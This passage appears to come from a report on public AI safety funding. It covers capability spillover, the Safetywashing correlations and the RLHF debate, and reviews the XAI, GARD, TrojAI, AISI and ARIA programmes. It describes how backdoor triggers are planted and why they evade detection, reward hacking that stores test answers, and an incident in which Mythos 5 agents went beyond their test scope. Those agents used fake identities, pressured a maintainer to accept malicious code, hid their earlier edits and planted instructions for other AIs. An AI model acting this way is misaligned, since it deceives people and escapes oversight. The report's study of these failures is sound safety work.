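They also don't want alignment research to stop. They cite reports of people driven to suicide after conversations with poorly aligned models, and they expect criminals and terrorists to get more help from models without safeguards. The harm from misalignment would also grow as AI systems act with less human oversight. They call for independent audits, tests that reveal what information a model suppresses, and enough competition to give users a choice of models. Governments could pay for the audits and tests, although a government that wants to censor AI would be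 unlikely to.

Public funders can also choose research that is harder to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research has no comparably direct path to misuse, because it keeps a system's behaviour stable and does not give it new goals. However, a very robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct. They are more confident about governance, such as independent risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm, which could reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. On this view, the law and policy research at TRAILS is a safer use of public money than developing a new method for making models obey.

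### Where the two cases part

Better evidence could settle much of this disagreement. The two sides need to know whether safety faults keep companies from releasing systems, so that fixing the faults brings releases forward. They also need to know how much the research improves models' general abilities compared with safety, and whether companies would have done the same work later without public money. Other open questions are whether greater public confidence leads to enough extra spending to speed up AI development, and whether the people these programmes train take jobs they would not otherwise have had. For the cybersecurity programmes, the question is whether better tools for finding flaws help the people who repair software more than those who attack it.

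## Whether safety research can be separated from capability research

For years, people argued mostly from intuition about which kinds of safety research also make AI more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the link by checking whether the models that scored as safest on common safety tests were simply the most capable ones. Where they are, a company can raise its safety score by training a bigger model and then advertise a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety, a practice the researchers call *safetywashing*.

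### From test scores to a capabilities correlation

The method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability test. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the tests with the widest spread of scores would not dominate the result.

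They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 columns to one number per model. This technique gives each test a weight and adds up the weighted scores, using the weights that spread the models' totals as far apart as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always spread the totals further.) A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so the total works as a measure of general ability. This capability score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' test scores. A tiny model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

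Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety test, with a higher score always meaning safer, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. When no two models tie, the formula is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

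Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on a safety test. Only the third and fourth models change places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. This test mostly measures capability. If the safety ranks are instead 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3, the squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 26, and the correlation is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3. On this test, the more capable models tend to do slightly worse.

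Ren and colleagues call the result a safety test's *capabilities correlation* and express it as a percentage, so 0.9 becomes 90 per cent. They treat anything below 40 per cent as low. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, so a safety test that reaches this level adds little to what a capability test would show.

### The results by area

About half of the safety tests correlated closely with capabilities. The table gives examples from 2024 and similar aims from the public programmes.

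| What a safe model does | Test | Capabilities correlation | Similar aim in public programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | Following specifications |
| Recognizes right and wrong | ETHICS | 82.2% | Reflecting people's values |
| Avoids popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | Accuracy |
| Does not just echo the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% | Acting in people's interest |
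| Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | Acting in people's interest |
| Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −37.3% | Fairness |
| Copes with deliberately tricky sentences | ANLI | 81.5% | Robustness |
| Resists jailbreaks that people have written | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | Robustness, preventing misuse |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyber-attacks | WMDP (cybersecurity) | −86.0% | Preventing misuse |

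Training bigger models already gives companies much of the accuracy that NSF wants and much of the ability to follow specifications. People prefer clever answers, so tests of what people prefer partly measure cleverness. Ren and colleagues also compared scores on the safety tests with the computing power used to train each model, and found nearly the same correlations (79.8 per cent for MT-Bench and 83.1 per cent for TruthfulQA).

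Whether more capable models do better on tests of values depends on whether the test measures knowledge or behaviour. They are better at recognizing what people consider wrong, but they are also more likely to tell users what they want to hear. If the TRAILS researchers who build algorithms to reflect people's values tested those algorithms only for moral knowledge, the next big commercial model would probably score higher, so a test of behaviour would be more informative.

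A fairness grant can likewise support either safety or capability research. The ambiguous BBQ questions describe a situation without saying, for example, which of two people committed a crime, so a fair model should not guess. Another version of the test supplies the answer in the text. It mainly tests reading and has a capabilities correlation of 76.8 per cent. BBQ includes this version only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

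NSF and DARPA also want AI that can identify the limits of its competence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Ren and colleagues correlated two measures of calibration with models' accuracy on a general knowledge test, instead of with the capability score. The correlation was 20.1 per cent for root mean squared calibration error and 95.5 per cent for the Brier score.

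The gap arises because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model always gives 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another always gives 95 per cent and is right 95 per cent of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero. But in a simple version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and the second about 0.05 (0.95 × 0.05). A team that used the Brier score to compare its model with others could get the best result just by having the more accurate model.

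More capable models do better on older robustness tests but not against newer attacks. Language models handle tricky sentences better as they become more capable, and image models with higher general accuracy do better on photographs that are naturally hard to classify (a correlation of 97.9 per cent). More capable models are no better at resisting jailbreaks or images that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel (−41.8 per cent). The TRAILS drone project deals with surprises in city streets, so it is probably closer to the test with hard photographs. Research on deliberate attacks looks more separate from capability research.

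Safety scores on tests of weapons knowledge have some of the strongest correlations with capability, and these are negative. More capable models know more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so they score as less safe. Ren and colleagues say developers cannot easily use these tests for safetywashing, since a bigger model makes the score worse. However, a very weak model passes because it knows almost nothing. The tests may also penalise ACTION's work, because a cyber-defence agent that gets better at finding flaws will probably know more of what they count as dangerous.

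There are no figures for much of the research that governments fund. Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established tests, such as transparency and hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Interpretability, one of AI Forge's main subjects, therefore remains unmeasured. Most of the work at TRAILS is also unmeasured, because no test of a language model can measure research on law or public participation.

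Ren and colleagues suspect that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants, although they do not count how often this happens. Reviewers may find it hard to tell from a written proposal alone. Before anyone took measurements, much the same argument could have supported work on tricky sentences and work on jailbreaks, since both concern a model's worst-case performance rather than its average. Ren and colleagues therefore want anyone who creates a safety test to report its capabilities correlation, and funders could make this a condition of a grant.

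### What the correlation means for a grant

A capabilities correlation measures how closely safety scores track general capability across existing models. It does not show what a particular research project would change, which is what a funder needs to know. Large models may do well on both mathematics and TruthfulQA because their developers spent more on training. A method that makes one of those models more truthful could still leave its mathematical ability unchanged.

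Researchers could measure capability spillover directly by applying the new method to a single model and running safety and capability tests before and after. If the safety score rose from 60 to 75, a rise in the capability score from 70 to 70.5 would indicate little spillover, while a rise from 70 to 85 would indicate a lot. The correlation between safety and capability scores across the industry's models would be the same in both cases.

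Ren and colleagues recognize this distinction, saying that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on one model, even though it is misleading across models. But they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons. Early work on image recognition used robustness measures that adjusted for a model's general ability, and later researchers moved away from them. Once a test becomes popular, developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores in the easiest way, usually by training a more capable model. This is a good reason to design better tests, but the correlation still does not measure the effect of a grant.

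The correlation is more useful for judging whether public funding achieves something that would not happen anyway. If bigger models do better on a safety test year after year, the problem will probably shrink without public money. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow. On the 2024 figures, that would favour research on sycophancy over research on popular misconceptions.

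The capabilities correlation uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't measure how safe they are or how quickly they improve. Suppose five models delete hospital records by mistake in 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 per cent of jobs, with the most capable model making the fewest mistakes. The correlation is 100 per cent, but no hospital should use any of these models. If each new generation lowers the error rate by only one percentage point, there may be a good case for paying someone to solve the problem sooner.

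A low correlation does not prove that a project is worthwhile either. A test that produced random scores would have a correlation near zero but measure nothing. A project can also improve a property that has little to do with capabilities by inventing a training method that companies then use to improve capabilities too.

The 2024 figures are also less precise than they look. With 26 models, a correlation must be above roughly 0.39 or below −0.39 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the result for ambiguous bias questions does not quite reach that threshold. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to make correlations stronger. Frontier models are much closer in ability, so differences in how companies train them could matter more.

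### Evidence from newer models

Companies have long since replaced the models that *Safetywashing* tested. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full analysis on the models of 2025 and 2026, but several newer studies test parts of it with other measures of capability and safety.

Benchmark results differ on whether more capable models are also safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency to behave dangerously, for example in cybersecurity, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The correlation between safety and ratings was only about 0.10. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had a high rating, was much less inclined to behave dangerously than most of the models rated above it. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents that operate a computer generally behaved more safely on long tasks if they were better at following instructions. Even so, many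 of the openly available models acted on assumptions they had not checked.

The disagreement may partly come from how each test treats failure. *LPS-Bench* leaves out runs in which the agent could not carry out the task. AgentHarm, which asks agents to do harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the results with the models' scores on two tests of academic knowledge.

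In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their general knowledge scores when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to spotting unsafe records and clearing harmless ones, but only 0.16 when they counted just the harmless records. The test's official score has a different problem, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 out of 1, outscoring five of the 21 real models.

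Wang and colleagues also found that correlations weakened as they added models. For harmless records, the correlation fell from 0.85 across their first nine models to 0.16. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models at first behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Across 40 models it was −0.16, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true relationship may not have changed. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. This suggests that companies' choices matter, but Wang and colleagues warn that they cannot establish cause and effect from this comparison.

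Safety may also not be a single quality that has one correlation with capabilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Britain's AI Security Institute, analysed eight safety tests on up to 192 models. It used a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A single safety score explained only 47 per cent of the differences between the models, while three scores explained 77 per cent. The researchers called the three scores refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but could not tell from their data whether two would have been enough.

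Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 across the tests. A funder that asks for a higher overall safety score could therefore get a model that refuses everything, including a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not measure general capabilities, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 2024 correlations. But they show why a project should report results for each kind of safety separately.

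The most relevant studies for a funder test the effects of changing a model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety-specific training made agents much less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict. If that holds more widely, researchers can improve at least some kinds of safety separately from capability.

In the reverse case, *RSI Arena* (2026) had ten AI agents train chat models, with instructions that did not mention safety. Three of the resulting models refused only 54, 63 and 64 per cent of harmful requests, while NVIDIA's own chat version refused 99 per cent. Training a model to be useful therefore does not ensure that it will refuse harmful requests. The untrained base model looked safe on two other tests, but only because it seldom gave a coherent answer. With just ten models, though, *RSI Arena* could not tell most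 correlations weaker than 0.65 from chance.

Funders could look at the research itself instead of inferring progress from finished models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest this for companies that use AI to do AI research. They propose staff surveys, tests of research skills and more expensive randomized comparisons to find out whether AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. They think safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. Public funders have the same difficulty, since it is much easier to show that a model solves more problems than to show that it has stopped deceiving people.

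### Learning from human feedback

The best-known dispute over capability spillover concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a way to train AI on people's judgements. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Researchers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people will prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Nobody has to write a rule for what makes an answer good, which helps with qualities such as tact that people recognize more easily than they can define.

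Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He saw it as a first step towards harder problems, such as how people can supervise AI whose work they cannot easily judge. OpenAI completed its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. A follow-up project refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

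Two months after that launch, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can make progress on difficult ones. Until somebody built RLHF, nobody could observe how it fails, and warnings about its failures would have persuaded few people. More ambitious safety proposals also depend on the same components. In one, two AI systems debate each other to help a person judge which is right, and researchers still have to train the systems on that person's verdicts.

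Christiano accepted that RLHF makes AI more useful but thought it had little effect on the pace of progress, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good examples, and someone else would soon have developed RLHF. He guessed that his own work between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thought it would be unwise to keep AI less useful on purpose, because people would underestimate what AI could do and have less time to adjust when they found out.

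In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The critic said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and thought it had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of extra investment. The critic also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon, because only Anthropic, apart from OpenAI, had set up its own system for it, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI.

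Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation and made it easy to use, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He saw only a modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without. But as another commenter noted, OpenAI had apparently trained the model without RLHF on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, so the comparison measures only the effect of the reinforcement learning step, not the full effect of human feedback.

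A few weeks later the critic offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as another comparison. It had apparently been trained without RLHF, and the critic considered it too badly behaved to be a viable product. This would suggest that RLHF mattered a great deal commercially. However, the claim about Sydney's training was an outsider's guess, and other mistakes by Microsoft could have caused the bad behavior.

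The disagreement became smaller when the two put numbers on it. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, very powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic thought this $10 billion would speed up AI three to five times as much as the same amount of ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building very powerful systems. These figures are all guesses about the effect of ChatGPT, which owed its success to more than RLHF.

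Another commenter thought that RLHF could not have done any good, because either companies would have developed it anyway and safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, or companies would not have and the researchers sped up AI. Christiano answered that timing matters even for something that would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

Christiano's answer works only if safety researchers made good use of the head start. If they developed RLHF two years before companies would have, they gained two years to study its faults and build better methods on it, but companies also gained two years to build products with it. Christiano said the most convincing argument against the value of his work was that most of the follow-up research had not worked very well with GPT-3. If so, the early start did less for safety than he had hoped, at least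 at first.

A government considering whether to fund RLHF in 2017 could not have learned much from a capabilities correlation, because there were no modern chatbots to compare. It would have had to ask which problems the research would solve and who else wanted them solved. Christiano himself does not count every improvement to RLHF as progress in alignment. He favours research on questions whose answers people cannot easily check, on rare failures with very serious consequences, and on models whose answers appear to leave out relevant information the models have learned.

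## What trust and robustness programmes have produced

DARPA started its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2017. That programme and two later American ones on attacks against AI systems have ended, so people can now judge them by their results as well as their proposals. Useful questions about each programme are what the funder wanted, what the researchers delivered, who uses their work, and whether it bears on catastrophic risk.

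It is hardest to establish whether anyone has used the research. A company may call public research relevant to its work, or even help pay for it, without changing any model because of it. Most published accounts also come from people who ran or funded the programmes. Nobody seems to have compared any programme's results with what similar researchers achieved without the money.

### Explanations and altered images

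DARPA's XAI programme sought AI systems that users could understand and trust to the right degree. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the research teams' work on models that are easier to explain, ways to present explanations, and what people need from an explanation. For example, if a model labels a photograph as showing a missile launcher, but the parts of the picture it highlights as most influential are all trees, an analyst has good reason to doubt the answer.

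When the programme ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed what had succeeded and failed. Two of the reviewers, David Gunning and Matt Turek, worked at DARPA, so the review was not independent.

XAI is only indirectly related to catastrophic risk. Operators who know when to overrule a machine are less likely to let it make a disastrous mistake. But XAI was meant to help users decide whether to rely on an answer, not to show whether a model is hiding something, which is what people who fear losing control of AI want to know. An explanation can satisfy a user and still misdescribe what the model computes. Explanations can also help engineers make AI more capable. If they learn that their model recognizes launchers by the trees around them, they can add pictures of launchers in deserts, and the next version will recognize launchers more accurately.

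DARPA's next programme in this area, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that needed less and less knowledge of the target and kept getting past new defences.

GARD mainly produced tools for testing defences. Its testbed, Armory, lets researchers test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the defence still works. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers four kinds of attack: fooling a finished model, tampering with its training data, copying it by asking it many questions, and working out private facts about the data it was trained on. DARPA (2021) acknowledged that the library began outside GARD and that the programme was helping it mature, so public funding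 can be credited with improving the library but not with creating it.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, also lists training materials and a dataset of adversarial patches, which are patterns that mislead a model when they appear in a picture. It credits researchers from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, MITRE and Two Six Technologies. Google's participation shows that people at a leading AI company helped with the work, but not that Google changed a model because of it. The best-documented transfer was to the Pentagon itself. Turek said DARPA had given GARD's defensive tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (DefenseScoop, 2024), but the handover doesn't show how much the office has used them since.

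GARD probably did little to advance general AI capabilities. In the 2024 correlations, image models with higher general accuracy were no better at resisting pixel-by-pixel attacks, so DARPA was funding work on a problem that bigger models did not solve. The benefit for reducing catastrophic risk is also modest, since most of GARD's tools are for classifiers. But testing defences against strong and varied attacks is just as useful when the defence is meant to stop a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon.

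### Finding hidden backdoors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI programme in 2020. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that somebody hides in a model and that only a particular input, called the trigger, activates. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA first wanted ways to detect trojans. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing the trojans researchers found.

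Suppose an attacker supplies some of the training pictures for a model that reads road signs. The attacker adds a small yellow square to several hundred pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The model learns to read normal signs correctly, but also learns that a yellow square means a speed limit. It passes an ordinary test because the test pictures contain no yellow squares. If the attacker later puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, a self-driving car that uses the model may not stop.

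IARPA required TrojAI's researchers to solve this by inspecting the finished model rather than looking for the doctored pictures, since many organizations buy or download models and never see the training data. NIST and three other laboratories tested the detection programs on models the researchers had not seen, so nobody could tune a detector to the answers. The tests were therefore separate from the development work. However, Reese, IARPA's programme manager, wrote the final report with the testers and the researchers, so the account of the whole programme is IARPA's own.

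One of the two main methods the researchers developed is *weight analysis*. A program looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, without giving the model any input. This method is fast, and it works best when the model is small and the researchers have similar models to compare it with.

In *trigger inversion*, a program works backwards to find the trigger. For the road-sign model, it would take pictures of many other signs and search for the smallest patch that makes the model read them all as speed-limit signs. It would then repeat the search for every other kind of sign. If most of the patches it finds cover a fifth of the picture but one covers only a hundredth, that one is probably the yellow square or something with the same effect.

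Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, but it takes far more computing power. Weight analysis was much less effective on large, complex models, where the trace of a trojan is too faint to stand out statistically. Neither method transferred easily between kinds of AI, so a team whose detector worked on image models had to do a lot of new work before it could inspect language models.

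No one has yet found a way to remove a trojan without damaging the rest of the model. The researchers could reduce the threat but could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

The most important negative result concerns large language models, which Reese and colleagues call a "security crisis". They say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. A program can search for a trigger in an image by adjusting the pixels of a patch gradually and checking whether each change helps, but it can't adjust a word gradually. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has 125 trillion possible triggers that are three items long. An attacker can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

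Even a good detector could be hard to use outside a contest, where trojans may be much rarer. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of models with trojans and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If half of 1,000 test models have trojans, it flags 450 of those and 50 clean models, so nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only one of 1,000 downloaded models has a trojan, it flags about 100 clean models and probably the bad one, so about 99 out of 100 alarms are false. A company would have to check about 100 models another way or discard them.

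The researchers also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. For example, a model may learn from its training pictures to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit this. Some of TrojAI's methods can help find such faults. Fixing them makes the model harder to attack and better at recognizing objects in unusual settings, such as cows on a beach, so this part of the work also improves capabilities somewhat.

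TrojAI's datasets have helped researchers around the world develop new methods, although Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside involvement. This research use is different from a company inspecting a frontier model before release.

TrojAI bears more directly on loss of control than XAI or GARD does. A model that behaves well in tests but pursues other aims once it is in use would look, from the outside, much like one with a trojan. Its trigger might be its own judgement that nobody is testing it, and current detectors miss abstract triggers of this sort. TrojAI showed that researchers were far from solving this problem. AI companies have little commercial reason to fund and publish such a finding, so public money probably mattered here.

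### The American university grants

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was unusually strict about excluding projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy. Under its call for proposals, a project to build a more accurate medical model would not qualify just because the model would harm fewer patients. NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and announced $10.9 million in awards in 2023.

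That rule came a year before Ren and colleagues asked researchers to report capabilities correlations. But it applies to what applicants promise, so finding out whether it worked would require measuring the spillover from the finished methods. NSF does not seem to have published any such measurement.

There also seems to be no independent evaluation of TRAILS or ACTION, which are a little over three years into their five-year awards. The number of papers they publish would be a poor measure of their effect on safety. A better measure for TRAILS would be whether organizations change how much they rely on AI after using its methods, and whether they become more cautious when they should. For ACTION, a better measure would be whether agents built with its methods can catch an attack like the one on the city's water supply while raising few false alarms.

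### The British grant schemes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reduced the risk of spillover in its Systemic Safety Grants by excluding work on AI models. In AISI's example, training a model to be more factual would be out of scope, while studying how society copes with AI-generated misinformation could qualify. AISI gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how to protect infrastructure and social systems that depend on AI, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*.

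Such research can do little to speed up the development of AI models, and it cannot make a frontier model safer. Its value depends on whether hospitals, banks and regulators act on it. AISI does not appear to have published an overall assessment of the results.

The £5 million Challenge Fund paid for research on misuse and human control as well as on protecting infrastructure. An official notice from Contracts Finder (2025) put the grants at £50,000 to £200,000, so the budget would cover 25 to 100 projects. Each grant is about enough to employ one or two researchers for a year, or a few at most. There also seems to be no public evaluation of the fund, so its record consists of its aims and whatever the individual teams publish.

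AISI's Alignment Project is much bigger. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by the time AISI announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, or about £450,000 per project on average. AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans before a final expert review, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

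The three projects AISI chose to describe differ a lot in their likely spillover. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using economics to study what rules and incentives should surround AI systems, and how remembering or deliberately forgetting affects a system's behaviour. This work seems unlikely to produce a much more capable model.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building Scientist AI, a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive people or pursue hidden aims. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its information, and the same technique could make ordinary commercial models more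 accurate.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are working on an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. With current optimizers, developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions the training will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to steer training away from solutions in which the model only appears to behave well. The researchers will also test whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, AI companies will want it, whether or not the project improves safety. The project is still defensible, but the researchers should report its effects on both safety and performance, including training speed, and AISI could make this a condition of future grants.

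None of these projects has had much time to produce results. OpenAI, one of the fund's backers, said that its support "complements our internal alignment work", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. This suggests that OpenAI considers the research relevant, but does not mean that it has used any of it. The company also said that its money would not influence which projects AISI chose, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI wants outsiders to explore ideas that do not fit one company's plans, so its engineers may find many of those ideas hard to use.

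AISI had planned to take applications for a second round in the summer of 2026. By August it had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. This makes the fund harder to plan around for researchers who need several years to develop a theory.

### From safe AI to secure software

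The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has changed direction more than any other discussed here, and ARIA has been open about why.

ARIA's original plan, published in early 2024, was to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper". Suppose an AI system helps run a power grid. Engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI would then have to prove that its way of controlling the grid stays within that limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof and let the AI control the grid only if the proof was valid, so nobody would need to trust the AI itself. ARIA hoped that working examples would help persuade other countries to require gatekeepers for all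 powerful AI.

The programme included money to train specialized AI that could write such proofs, but in November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition for that work shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so companies would probably soon develop many of the abilities he needed without public help. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had already thought he would probably reject every applicant.

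ARIA publicly decided that its money would add too little, which funders rarely do. It moved the £18 million it had set aside, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to tools for writing and checking proofs, according to Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who has since become director, also wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA now mainly wants to make society better able to withstand AI-related dangers, starting with cybersecurity.

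ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems such as power grids. It had assumed that companies might not openly release the most dangerous AI, but its *Safeguarded AI* says events have proved this wrong. The new plan is less ambitious about preventing catastrophe. A gatekeeper for all powerful AI would address loss of control directly, whereas verified software for a water company protects the water supply from attackers, including AI agents, but does not change the agents themselves.

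There is decent evidence that such verification can work. In an earlier DARPA programme, software with mathematical proofs of its security withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But writing the proofs by hand takes so much effort that few organizations do it for large systems. ARIA is betting that AI agents can write them with far less effort.

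A proof's usefulness also depends on a good specification. If engineers prove that a firewall blocks every kind of traffic on their list but forget to list one kind, an attacker can still get in even though the proof is valid. Ammann recognizes this problem, so part of the programme's money goes to helping people write specifications, spot hidden assumptions and check the work of many AI agents at once.

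Safeguarded AI also has the most openly intended capability spillover of these programmes. Dalrymple said that ARIA would release its tools free so that leading AI companies could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. A model trained to write code that passes tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, for example by writing a program that stores the answers to 100 test questions and fails on the next one. A model that has to prove its code correct for every possible input cannot pass this way. Better proof-writing would make ARIA's tools more useful for defence, and Dalrymple called this a "win-win".

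Whether it really is depends on how far the skill spreads. A model that reasons more rigorously may also get better at mathematics, software and AI research, and any company can use those gains for any purpose. But Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the specialized training applies here too. If AI companies were going to acquire these skills soon anyway, ARIA will not speed them up by much. He said the companies were eager for such training tasks, but he did not name any company that had used ARIA's tools.

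Results so far are preliminary. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with companies to test AI tools. By September 2026, several of the programme's theory projects had closed and many others were continuing, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann expects the most important uses to come from people outside it after it ends.

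### What the AI Security Institute found in August 2026

State testing produces knowledge much faster than research grants do. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organizations on the internet. The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well an agent can break into computers. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

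Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models in none of their 44. These percentages are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

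In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people files containing harmful code and hid instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

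Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It was trying to complete its task, and in some runs a mistake in AISI's instructions led it to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the information they needed. To test the limits of the models' abilities, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, and it could not yet tell how far they believed the whole exercise was fictional. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI considered the Mythos 5 case its clearest example so far of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

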